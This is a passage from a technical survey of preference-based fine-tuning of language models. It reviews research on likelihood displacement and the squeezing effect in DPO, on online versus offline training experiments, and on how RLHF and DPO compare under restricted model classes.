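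To test this, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two preference datasets by their CHES scores, took subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement for every model. Subsets with high scores made the preferred responses much less likely, while those with the lowest scores made them more likely. Neither the number of edits between the two responses in a pair nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

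The score partly measures length. A longer dispreferred response tends to raise it because most inner products between hidden embeddings are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback).

Displacement made two chat models refuse unsafe requests less often when Razin and colleagues trained them to refuse more. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a judge model preferred refusals. On the training prompts, DPO reduced the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on new prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the models were learning to prefer one refusal to another.

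Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Most of the high-scoring pairs contained two refusals or two harmful answers. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response, also prevented the fall, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

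IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, produced similar displacement in these experiments. For a single pair, its gradient has the same direction as DPO's but a different weight. IPO's finite target for the margin limits how far the policy moves in that direction but does not change which responses gain probability.

### Unlikely responses and the squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains the same fall through the part of the gradient that pushes the dispreferred response down. Lowering one token's log-probability by gradient descent lowers its logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 on a distribution over four tokens, first for pushing down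 the least likely token and then for pushing down the most likely one.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Token D had a probability of only 1%, yet pushing it down cut the probabilities of B and C almost in half and raised A's by nine percentage points. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They show that it is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the token being pushed down is less likely. When the step pushes down A itself, all the other tokens gain probability.

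Comparing two tokens at the same position does not cause this squeezing, because the upward push on the preferred token cancels the downward push's effect on the logits of all other tokens. If C is preferred to D in the example, one step with a weight of 1 raises C from 4% to 10%. But responses to a prompt usually share a beginning and then diverge. After they diverge, the upward push acts only on the preferred response and the downward push only on the dispreferred one. The downward push can then cause squeezing, and if the network represents the two texts similarly, the change will carry over to the preferred response.

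Ren and Sutherland's general formula also includes similarity. To first order, the change in one prediction after a training step is the product of the error on the training example, the similarity of the two inputs as measured by the network's gradients, and a factor that depends on the current probabilities. They assume that the relative similarities stay fairly stable during fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that the squeezing effect is more complicated with both upward and downward pushes and many tokens than in the simple case they prove.

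Ren and Sutherland's experiments used 5,000 training pairs and models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the preferred response, the dispreferred response and ChatGPT's rephrasings of both all fell. To find out where the probability had gone, they took the most likely next token at each position of the preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, or passes through the data. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the preferred response from −130 to −90. The model wouldn't necessarily write these most likely tokens as a response, because each is predicted from the preferred text before it and not from the model's own previous choices. But the increase does show that the distribution became much more concentrated on what was already likely.

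Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that preferred responses lose more probability during DPO when the model has had longer supervised fine-tuning beforehand. Ren and Sutherland later confirmed this. The finding fits the squeezing account, since longer fine-tuning makes the distribution more peaked.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune on both the preferred and dispreferred responses before DPO, so that the latter are no longer unlikely when DPO pushes them down. This makes the starting model slightly worse, with a win rate of 47% against the usual one. But after four epochs of DPO, the modified model won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also attributes squeezing in vision-language models to dispreferred responses that the model already finds very unlikely. DPO gives such pairs a small weight,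 but often not small enough to suppress the push on the dispreferred response.

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, refusal rates collapsed even though the models had generated both responses themselves. Unlikely dispreferred responses therefore can't be the only cause of displacement. The similarity of the two responses must also matter, even when neither is unusually improbable. Reinforcement learning can also cause displacement, because it lowers the probability of responses with low scores. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses sampled for the same prompt, and derives a score for finding harmful tokens before each update.

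### A gradient that depends on the choice of variable

A third explanation comes from Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities themselves and find that

(gradient for the dispreferred response) / (gradient for the preferred response) = −π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x).

If the preferred response has a probability of 10% and the dispreferred one 0.1%, the DPO loss's gradient with respect to the dispreferred response's probability is 100 times as large as its gradient with respect to the preferred one's. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO increasingly suppresses dispreferred responses and loses its ability to make preferred ones more likely, so probability shifts to unseen responses. They contrast this with a reward model, where the gradients for the two responses' scores are always equal and opposite.

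The calculation is correct, but the contrast comes from taking gradients with respect to probabilities. The DPO gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities, or the two implicit rewards, are also equal and opposite. A network's parameters act on logits, and converting a gradient with respect to a probability into one with respect to its logarithm multiplies it by that probability, which removes the factor of 100.

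When a reward model's scores for both responses in a pair fall, the scores of all responses to the prompt may simply have shifted by the same constant, which does not affect the RLHF policy. But when the probabilities of both responses fall in DPO, some other response must become more probable, because probabilities sum to 1.

Yan and colleagues also trained a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Over 2,000 epochs, the probability of the preferred responses first rose and then fell, while unseen responses gained probability. Each prompt had one response that was preferred in every comparison. If every combination of prompt and response had its own logit, that response's probability could never have fallen, so the decline must come from the weights that the prompts and responses share. The preferred responses did best when both responses in a pair started with a probability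 of 12%, and worse when one or both started at 2%, which is consistent with the squeezing effect.

One of their remedies, Flex-DPO, uses separate values of β for the two responses so that the probability of the dispreferred one falls more slowly. In a test on writing poems, β for the preferred response was 0.1. Lowering β for the dispreferred response helped at first, but going below about 0.08 gave no consistent improvement. Yan and colleagues suggest that when this value is too small, the method begins to resemble supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

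### Path or optimum?

Some displacement is present even at the optimum that DPO shares with RLHF, so not all of it is a failure of optimisation. At that optimum, a response gains probability only if its reward is above β log Z, a kind of average that gives extra weight to high rewards. As β approaches zero, this average approaches the highest reward available, so nearly every response except the best loses probability, including many that won their comparisons.

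The example from the derivation of DPO has three responses with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, ln 2 and ln 4. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the average log-probability of the winning responses rises by 0.27 at the optimum for β = 1. For β = 0.1 it falls by 3.2, because the policy produces the best response 99.9% of the time and the comparisons won by the other two responses pull the average down. This is likelihood displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition, but it occurs at the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, so perfectly optimised RLHF would show it too.

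Restricting the policy class can also cause harmful displacement at the optimum itself. In the model with one shared parameter, suppose annotators compare the preferred response only with the dispreferred one and choose it two thirds of the time. With β = 1, the loss has its unique minimum at θ = ln 2, where the preferred, dispreferred and third responses have probabilities 0.18, 0.09 and 0.73. Any optimiser that reaches the minimum produces this displacement, and stopping early only reduces it. Gopalan and colleagues' example of misspecification is of this kind.

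The path of training matters most when many policies minimise the loss, as in the earlier example with five responses, where nobody had compared E with anything. Gradient descent with a separate logit for each response raises the logits of the preferred responses, A and C, lowers those of B and D, and leaves E's unchanged. By the time the loss per pair falls to one millionth, A and C each have a probability of almost 50% and E has 0.05%. The policy that almost always writes E can have the same loss, but this path never approaches it.

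A language model is somewhere between these cases. It has enough parameters to fit almost any set of labels, as an unrestricted model would, but its gradient steps move related responses together, as in the restricted one. The experiments on displacement show that training sometimes moves towards harmful policies, although Razin and colleagues note that it is hard to predict in general which responses will gain probability.

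### Changing the speed without changing the optimum

If the policy class contains the optimal policy and the comparisons link all the responses, the choice of pairs does not change the population optimum, but it can change how quickly gradient descent reaches it. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) analyse this effect in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*. They assume a policy with a separate logit for every response, rewards between 0 and 1, and exact gradients, which would require unlimited labels at every step.

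Let d* be the true difference in reward between two responses and d the difference in implicit reward. The DPO step for this pair is proportional to σ(d*) − σ(d), which is approximately σ′(d) × (d* − d), where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The slope is 0.25 at d = 0 and 0.20 at d = 1. The same error therefore produces a smaller correction on a pair that the policy already separates, so no single step size removes the errors on all pairs at once.

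The solution is to sample each pair in proportion to 1/σ′(d), which has a convenient form:

1/σ′(d) = 2 + e^d + e^−d.

The constant 2 corresponds to pairs drawn uniformly. The other two terms correspond to pairs in which the sampler favors high implicit rewards for one response and low ones for the other. Mixing the two kinds of pair in the right proportion cancels the slope, and one step of the right size then leaves only an error proportional to the square of the previous error.

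Shi, Zhou and Du prove that the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T with uniform sampling and at most 0.611^(2^T − 1) with the mixed sampler. The first bound takes 27 steps to fall below one in a million, and the second takes five. These are upper bounds, but Shi, Zhou and Du also prove that in one problem with three responses, uniform sampling can shrink the error by no more than a roughly constant factor per step.

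Noise in the gradients removes much of this advantage. Shi, Zhou and Du show that the mixed sampler then reaches an error proportional to the noise in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of 1/noise. They do not prove a matching lower bound for uniform sampling.

They also adapted the sampler to language models and compared it with ordinary online DPO, using the same reward model to label the pairs and judge the results. After three rounds on a safety dataset, the win rate against the reference policy was 80.7% with the mixed sampler and 78.3% with ordinary sampling. On a second dataset, the win rates were 84.4% and 83.5% respectively, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

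### PILAF: bringing the DPO gradient closer to the RLHF gradient

The same cancellation can make online DPO follow nearly the same direction as the KL-regularised objective. Write J for that objective with the true reward. Its gradient is

∇J = ½ × average of (d* − d) × [∇ log π(y|x) − ∇ log π(y′|x)],

where y and y′ are two independent samples from the current policy. Ordinary online DPO draws the same pairs and has the same bracket, but it has σ(d*) − σ(d) in place of d* − d. For small errors this gives a pair with an implicit reward difference of 4 about 14 times less weight than a pair with a difference of 0.

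*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) corrects the weights by changing how pairs are sampled. Shi and colleagues used the same sampler in their counterexamples with restricted classes. Some pairs come from the current policy. In the rest, one response comes from a version of the policy with probabilities multiplied by exp(implicit reward), and the other from a version with probabilities divided by the same factor. Feng and colleagues prove that, with this sampler and a suitable weight for each prompt, the gradient of the DPO loss equals −∇J times a positive constant, plus an error that depends on the square of d* − d.

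The result is useful only if that error is small. Shi and colleagues bound its coefficient by δ / (6√3 σ′(R + δ)), where R is the largest reward and δ the largest error in an implicit reward difference. For R = 1 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.05. For R = 10 and δ = 1, it is above 5,700, which is too large to guarantee anything. In their example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, the restricted policy class forces an error of at least 10, which explains why PILAF could not fix online DPO there.

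The practical version for language models makes further approximations. It draws half the pairs from each source, even if the correct proportion is different, and builds the two modified policies one token at a time. The first policy's logits are (1 + β) times the original policy's minus β times the reference policy's. The second's are (1 − β) times the original policy's plus β times the reference policy's. Generating a pair takes on average 1.5 times as much computation as in ordinary online DPO, but requires no additional labels.

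Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward model in place of human annotators. New pairs arrived at every step and β was 0.1.

| Sampler | Reward | KL divergence from reference policy | KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online DPO | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight by implicit reward | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| PILAF | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

PILAF and ordinary sampling reached almost the same reward, but the PILAF policy stayed closer to the reference policy. The loss function, the starting model and the source of labels were the same, so the difference came from the choice of pairs. The theory predicts that longer training would close this gap if the policy class is adequate, but the experiment can't show whether it would have.

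### Quality during a run

Overoptimisation is a decline in quality while the training objective keeps improving. In DPO, it can happen even without displacement. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time, but the dataset has a single label, in favour of A. For a policy with separate logits and very small steps, the margin m after training time t, which is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, satisfies

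m + e^m = 1 + 2β²t.

With β = 1, the margin passes its correct value of 1.39 at t = 2.2 and reaches 5 at t = 76. The training loss falls throughout, because its minimum is at an infinite margin. The expected loss on new labels falls from 0.693 to 0.500 and then rises to 1.007, which is worse than before training. A run that stops near t = 2.2 gets the right margin, although its training loss is still falling.

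β affects how far the policy has moved from the reference policy at a given time, but not in the way one would expect from the KL-regularised objective. The table gives the change in the log-ratio of A to B.

| Training time t | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 2.90 |
| 1,000 | 29.0 | 7.60 |

A smaller β weakens the penalty, so the policy can move further in a long run. But β also multiplies the gradient, so in a short run a smaller β makes the policy move less. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient by its recent size, which removes most of this short-run effect. With or without this rescaling, the learning rate and the length of a short run can limit the policy's movement more than β does.

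Experiments give some idea of how this happens in language models. In Ren and Sutherland's comparison, the advantage of their modified training grew until the fourth epoch and then shrank. Between the fourth and sixth epochs, its win rate fell from 69% to 67% with ChatGPT as the judge and from 60% to 54% with Claude. Both models in each comparison had trained for the same number of epochs, so these figures don't show when either model was at its best. Yan and colleagues report that DPO's accuracy in ranking new pairs improved much more slowly after the second epoch, which they interpret as overfitting.

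Online labels describe the current policy's own responses, but they do not entirely remove the effect of the starting point. Feng and colleagues started online DPO from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset. With ordinary sampling, its divergence from the reference policy rose rapidly while its gains in reward shrank. With PILAF, the divergence fluctuated early, but the final policy had a higher reward and a much lower divergence.

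Developers need a measurement other than the training loss to decide when to stop training, because the training loss keeps falling during both harmful displacement and overfitting. The loss on held-out pairs can show that margins have grown too large, but not that probability has moved to responses outside the pairs, because it depends on the same two log-probabilities as the training loss. A falling log-probability for preferred responses is a warning sign of this shift, but with a small β it also falls on the way to the correct optimum. To tell these cases apart, developers have to sample responses from the policy during training and judge their quality.

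## Controlled experiments: the same loss on offline and online data

If two methods share their optima, training runs that match the conditions of the proof should produce equally good models. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction of their theorems. They trained the same language models with the same loss and the same human comparisons, and varied whether the models learned from the original pairs of responses (offline) or from new pairs they wrote themselves (online). Online training produced clearly better models. Swamy and colleagues then considered six explanations for the difference and found evidence that five are at best incomplete.

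### A test of the equivalence

The task was to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. Swamy and colleagues first fine-tuned models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models, on about 117,000 example summaries. From this checkpoint, they trained a policy with offline DPO and a separate reward model, both on the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons.

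For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. The policy then trained on these pairs with DPO, using the same hyperparameters and number of gradient steps as in the offline run. This design keeps the same loss, whereas many comparisons of RLHF with DPO also switch from a logistic loss to PPO. It also adds no human judgements, because the reward model was trained on the same comparisons as offline DPO. The policy generated all its summaries before each round of training, so this is a more limited form of online training than generating new ones at every step.

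Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points when both started from the fine-tuned checkpoint. The gap was about the same when they used smaller fractions of the preference data. They repeated the training with three random seeds, and GPT-4o judged the summaries of 600 posts. With that many posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the choice of posts is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

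In a second experiment, Swamy and colleagues started online training from the policy that offline DPO had produced. This improved the policy further and did better than a second epoch of offline DPO with the same number of steps. The reward model therefore still provided a useful signal, even though it was trained on comparisons that the policy had already been trained on.

GPT-4o's ratings might only reflect some quirk of the online summaries. To rule this out, Swamy and colleagues also scored the policies by the objective in their theory, which adds a KL penalty to a measure of how well the policy fits the preference data. The extra online round improved this score too, so offline DPO had not reached the optimum of that objective. Offline DPO may still have minimised its own loss, because a low DPO loss on a finite dataset doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence.

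### Remaining differences between the runs

Swamy and colleagues write that only the training data changed between offline and online DPO. Their appendix describes other differences that could affect the result.

One involves the sampling temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Two tokens whose logits differ by 0.5 have probabilities of 62% and 38% at temperature 1, but 99.3% and 0.7% at temperature 0.1. The policy generated its online summaries at temperature 0.1, and the online loss used probabilities computed at the same temperature. A given change in the logits therefore usually affects the implicit reward more in online training than in offline training, so β = 0.05 doesn't impose the same penalty in both.

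For the evaluation, the models wrote at temperature 0.01, at which they almost always choose the most likely token. The online runs had therefore trained on text similar to what GPT-4o judged, while the offline runs had trained on summaries from various other policies. This difference could account for part of the gap.

The second online round also changed the reference policy from the fine-tuned checkpoint to the policy that offline DPO had produced. If both rounds reached their optimum for the same reward r, each would multiply its reference policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), so together they would multiply the original probabilities by exp(2r/β). A single round with half the value of β has the same optimum, so some of the improvement could come from a weaker penalty. A second epoch of offline DPO keeps the original reference policy, so it doesn't weaken the penalty in this way.

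The reward model also trained with ten times DPO's learning rate. Its batch size was half of DPO's, so it took about 1,450 steps on the human comparisons, compared with 730 for DPO. These settings may well be sensible for each model. Swamy and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning offline DPO and found that a low learning rate worked much better. But the equivalence theorems require exact minimisation, and a single epoch at a low learning rate may be far from that.

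### Information, regularisation and optimisation

The most obvious explanation is that feedback on the policy's own responses is more useful than feedback on responses from another source. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't identify a mechanism, since online samples add no information about human preferences. In principle, one could calculate the best policy for a given reward without sampling from the policy.

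This is an argument about information, not an experimental test. It shows that an ideal learner wouldn't need online samples, but gradient descent on a neural network isn't an ideal learner. The choice of pairs can change which policy is optimal in a restricted class, and how quickly training approaches the optimum in an unrestricted one. Online samples could help in either way without adding information.

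Another explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference policy, as the coverage theorems of Song and colleagues suggest. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but give four reasons why it can't be the whole cause:

- Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the gap to online methods.
- SimPO, a method with no reference policy, performs well on several benchmarks.
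- Online methods also win on some tasks where staying close to the reference policy has little value.
- Their own offline and online runs used the same regulariser.

The same DPO loss can keep a policy closer to the reference when the training pairs contain responses the policy is likely to generate, so the last reason is weaker than it looks.

Xu and colleagues suggested that offline training is a harder optimisation problem. Swamy and colleagues reply that both of their runs used the same optimiser and the same number of samples. They also consider a subtler version, in which redundant data make a solution easier to compute, just as filling in extra squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve even if the original squares already determined the answer. To test this, they also generated online pairs for the posts in the fine-tuning dataset. This more than doubled the online training set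 but barely improved the win rate.

This result counts against the idea that more redundant pairs would keep helping, but the original online pairs might already have provided all the computational benefit available. Two datasets can also differ in how easy they are to train on, even with the same optimiser. For instance, Ren and Sutherland found that DPO does more damage when the dispreferred responses are very unlikely under the policy, which is rarely true of summaries the policy has just written at a low temperature.

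### Wider data and better generalisation

The best public reward models have trained on more varied data than developers usually use for offline DPO, so perhaps reward models make better use of variety. Swamy and colleagues give a maze as an example where this must be true. A model can learn the reward from just some examples of paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, compared with any other paths, but to learn the best policy directly it needs comparisons that establish the right direction in every cell.

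One experiment tested this explanation for summaries on a narrow dataset. The fine-tuned policy wrote two summaries of each post, and GPT-4o picked the better one. Offline DPO and the reward model both trained on these pairs. A round of online training still improved the offline DPO policy, so the advantage of online training doesn't depend on a wide dataset. The experiment can't show whether more varied data would help a reward model more than a policy.

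Online DPO starting from the fine-tuned checkpoint, however, only matched offline DPO on this dataset. This didn't surprise Swamy and colleagues, since the online run amounts to relabelling the same policy's summaries with a reward model instead of GPT-4o. The result suggests that the source of the responses mattered in the main experiment, where the offline pairs came from other policies and online DPO did far better. But the labeller also changed, from humans for the original pairs to GPT-4o for the new ones. GPT-4o also judged the results, so using its labels could have helped offline DPO.

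The fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better than policies to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues found that their reward models were already more accurate than the policies on familiar responses, so better generalisation would itself need an explanation. They asked why a reward model and a policy differ at all when both start from the same checkpoint and train on the same data.

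### A simple reward as a shortcut

Swamy and colleagues base their explanation on a "generation-verification gap", meaning that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In the maze, a short rule is enough to distinguish good paths from bad ones, but the best policy must specify a direction for every cell. They suggest that a good summary is also easier to recognise than to write.

When the reward and policy classes match, the learner must choose from an equally large set of functions in both cases, so a simpler target alone doesn't help. The explanation needs a second assumption, that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, perhaps because of the implicit bias of gradient descent. Under that assumption, the first stage of RLHF finds a simple reward, and the second finds a policy that is optimal for it. The two stages therefore search only the policies that are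 optimal for some simple reward, while offline DPO searches the whole policy class.

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under realizability conditions, two-stage RLHF gives the same policy as fitting the preference data directly within this smaller set of policies. Offline training would therefore do just as well if it could stay within the set, but they see no clear way to enforce this without first training a reward model. In the version published in 2026, they describe the benefit as a saving in data. Shi and colleagues' two-token problem, in which a sparse reward leads to a dense policy, shows that such a saving is mathematically possible.

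If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when writing a good response is no harder than judging one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries. With so few tokens, the policy hardly has to plan ahead, so the best policy is about as simple as the reward. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and judged the results on 6,000 posts. Adding an online round after offline DPO raised the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.

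Other explanations predict a smaller gap here too. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the offline pairs cover a larger share of the summaries the policy might generate. Short summaries also leave less room for the policy to improve.

In the second test, the summaries stayed long but the reward became more complicated. Swamy and colleagues used ROUGE-L, a metric that roughly counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. A perfect reward model would have to store the reference summary for every post, and a policy that stored the references could copy them. Online training did not improve on offline DPO. A second epoch of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached the maximum.

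Here the offline pairs came from the fine-tuned policy, as in the narrow dataset that GPT-4o labelled. An online round after offline DPO helped on that dataset but not on this one, so the source of the pairs can't explain the difference. Another possible cause is the reward model. Its scores may be poor because it has no access to the reference summaries of posts outside its training data, and no account of online training predicts a benefit from poor scores.

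The constant gap of 10 to 12 points is also hard to interpret. Swamy and colleagues' explanation implies that the gap should disappear with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the right policy everywhere. They suggest that the available dataset is still far too small for that, and that the reward model learns more complicated functions as the data grow. This may be true, but then their explanation fits a constant gap as well as a shrinking one.

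If learning a reward first saves data, online DPO from the fine-tuned checkpoint should have beaten offline DPO on the narrow dataset too, but it only matched it. Swamy and colleagues count the whole experiment as support because the second online round helped. They claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others, not that they proved it. They also predict that online training will have a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning, such as conversations with many turns.

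### The same pairs in a different order

Swamy and colleagues first considered the value of online samples as an explanation, which came partly from earlier experiments at Google DeepMind. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained T5X models with the IPO loss, both on a fixed dataset and on responses that the policy generated at every step. Their four datasets covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

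Tang and colleagues replaced human annotators with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which relabelled all the pairs. For offline IPO, they trained the policy directly on these labels. For online IPO, they trained a smaller preference model on the same labels, and it then labelled the policy's new responses. The policy and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters. Because the large model defined the true preferences, they could measure the policy's real quality at every stage of training.

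Tang and colleagues compared online and offline IPO policies at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, so that a method couldn't score higher just by moving further from it. For both methods, quality rose and then fell as divergence increased. Online IPO generally did better at a given divergence, and its peak quality was higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. They tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for offline IPO but used fixed settings for online IPO, so the tuning favoured the offline method.

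The design may have favoured online training because the preference model took both responses as input together, so it could represent inconsistent preferences that a policy's implicit reward can't. The two methods therefore had different model classes. Swamy and colleagues largely avoid this difference by using an ordinary reward model.

Tang and colleagues' most informative experiment tested whether the order of the data matters. They saved all 128,000 pairs from an online run (4,000 steps of 32 pairs) and used them as an offline dataset. Offline training on the pairs in their original order is mathematically the same as the online run, and it gave almost the same results. They then shuffled the pairs and trained again from the same starting policy. On three of the four datasets, the result was little better than training on the original offline data, but on the fourth, Chatbot Arena, it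 came close to online training. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, but quality fell considerably as they were shuffled more.

The starting policy, the loss and the set of pairs were the same, so the empirical optima were the same. The difference must come from the path that training took. In the original order, each pair compares responses that the current policy is likely to generate. After shuffling, training may use pairs early on that only a much later policy would have generated. Shuffling doesn't change which responses the dataset contains, so coverage in that sense can't explain this result.

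Tang and colleagues also replaced the responses in the offline dataset with ones from the starting policy and from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 steps. They used the large preference model to label every new pair.

| Source of the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, similar to the starting policy's responses | Hard to beat |
| Starting policy and step 800 | Similar to the original dataset, better or worse depending on the task |
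| Step 800 and step 4,000 | Worse than pairs that include the starting policy |
| Both from step 4,000 | Only slightly better than the starting policy |

Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy, which makes the early part of offline training resemble online training. Training on responses from the policy at step 4,000 hardly helped, even though that policy was much stronger than the starting policy. A large difference in quality within each pair wasn't enough to improve training either.

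Tang and colleagues say the result for step 4,000 contradicts the theory of IPO, which they take to predict a policy better than the one that generated the data. But IPO also penalises moving away from the starting policy, so its optimum is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the starting policy and could still do worse than the policy that generated the data. A slight improvement over the starting policy is therefore consistent with the theory.

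### Good classifiers and good writers

A policy trained with IPO or DPO can also act as a classifier by predicting that people prefer the response with the higher implicit reward. Tang and colleagues tested whether offline policies write worse responses because they are worse classifiers. On the original dataset, offline policies predicted 60% to 70% of preferences correctly, while online policies predicted less than half correctly. Yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, classification accuracy had little correlation with response quality.

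The log-probability of preferred responses in the original dataset fell in every run, most of all in offline training. This drop, called likelihood displacement, helps explain how a policy can get better at classifying responses without getting much better at generating them.

None of the policies, online or offline, predicted preferences between its own responses significantly better than chance. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the theoretical optimum of IPO ranks every pair of responses correctly. All these policies were therefore far from that optimum, so a theorem about optima was little help in predicting which of them would be best.

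Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response of each pair. Online training kept its advantage except on Chatbot Arena, so the gap can occur even when the loss doesn't push down dispreferred responses. But with fine-tuning, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. The order of the pairs mattered much more for IPO, which fits the theory that pushing down unlikely responses has harmful side effects.

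Larger policies narrowed the gap between offline and online training but didn't close it. Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and kept the same preference model. On two of the three tasks they tested, training on shuffled online data came much closer to online training as the policy grew. Training on the original offline data caught up more slowly, and it isn't clear whether the remaining gap would close. The larger models also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, so size wasn't the only change.

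Both groups' experiments suggest that the source of the responses matters. Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO started from the fine-tuned checkpoint lost its advantage when the offline pairs also came from that checkpoint, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding about the starting policy. Swamy and colleagues then found that a new round of sampling helped again, as continual sampling did for Tang and colleagues. A simple reward might still make the labels on these samples more accurate, so both explanations can be right.

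### Weakening one model on purpose

Shi and colleagues tested a different prediction, that the better method depends on which model is too restricted. They trained GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) to give harmless answers, and treated harmlessness scores from another model of the same size as the true reward.

Shi and colleagues weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers on a dataset of safety preferences. When the reward model was meant to be strong, RLHF used the true reward directly. Both methods trained on the policy's own responses, and the researchers repeated each run with three seeds.

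| Reward in RLHF | Policy | Prediction for unlimited data | Better method in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | Full | Equal | RLHF, increasingly so for larger rewards |
| True reward | Half frozen | RLHF at least as good | RLHF |
| Weak reward model | Full | DPO at least as good | DPO |
| Weak reward model | Half frozen | Either | DPO |

As predicted, RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. DPO also did better when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a particularly poor reward model.

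The first row shows a difference even though neither model was meant to be restricted. Shi and colleagues replaced PPO with a squared loss that fits the policy's implicit reward differences to the reward differences on pairs of its own responses. Online DPO used the exact preference probabilities computed from the true reward. The two methods therefore used equivalent information about each pair but different losses.

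As in the analysis of online sampling, DPO corrects a pair in proportion to σ(d*) − σ(d), where d* is the true reward difference and d the implicit one, while the squared loss corrects it in proportion to d* − d. At the start of training, d is zero, and for true differences of 0.4, 1 and 4, DPO's correction is 99%, 92% and 48% of d*/4, its approximate value for small differences. Scaling up all the rewards therefore makes DPO underweight the pairs with the largest differences, relative to the squared loss. The two methods follow different paths during training, although they have the same optimum.

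This makes the second row harder to interpret, because RLHF's advantage with a partially frozen policy could come partly from the difference in losses that already appears with a full policy. The test is whether freezing layers widens the gap at the same reward scale. Freezing layers may also slow training, and half of GPT-2-large still has hundreds of millions of parameters, so it's unclear whether the best policy was outside the restricted class.

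In the third row, online DPO received exact preference probabilities from the true reward for every new pair, while RLHF relied on a weak reward model trained on a fixed dataset. DPO's advantage may therefore come from better feedback as well as from avoiding a restricted reward class. With ordinary offline DPO, both methods would have only the fixed dataset.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small, and they cite results from larger ones that fit their predictions. For example, Ivison and colleagues found that RLHF could beat DPO on models from the Tulu 2 family when it had a good reward model. Shi and colleagues also cite Swamy and colleagues' experiment with the narrow dataset, where online DPO from the fine-tuned checkpoint gave no advantage, and take this as a sign that the policy class was too restricted for online data to help. But the offline pairs in that experiment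 already came from the starting policy, which would also explain why new pairs from the same policy added little.

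## Controlled experiments: reward models against policies used as reward models

Because a DPO policy's implicit reward can rank responses, researchers can train a policy and an explicit reward model on the same pairs and compare how well they rank responses in new pairs. This comparison involves no reinforcement learning or online sampling. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues reported first results suggesting that DPO policies did about as well as PPO policies on unfamiliar data, but they called for a fuller study of how DPO generalises compared with an explicit reward. Later experiments mostly favour the explicit reward model, though the gap varies widely and sometimes reverses.

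### Two scores from one network

Both kinds of reward model can be initialized from the same language model and trained with the same logistic loss. An explicit reward model takes the hidden embedding h at the end of the response and computes the reward ⟨u, h⟩, where u is a trainable vector. The implicit reward depends on the hidden embedding before every token, because the policy uses each embedding to predict the next token.

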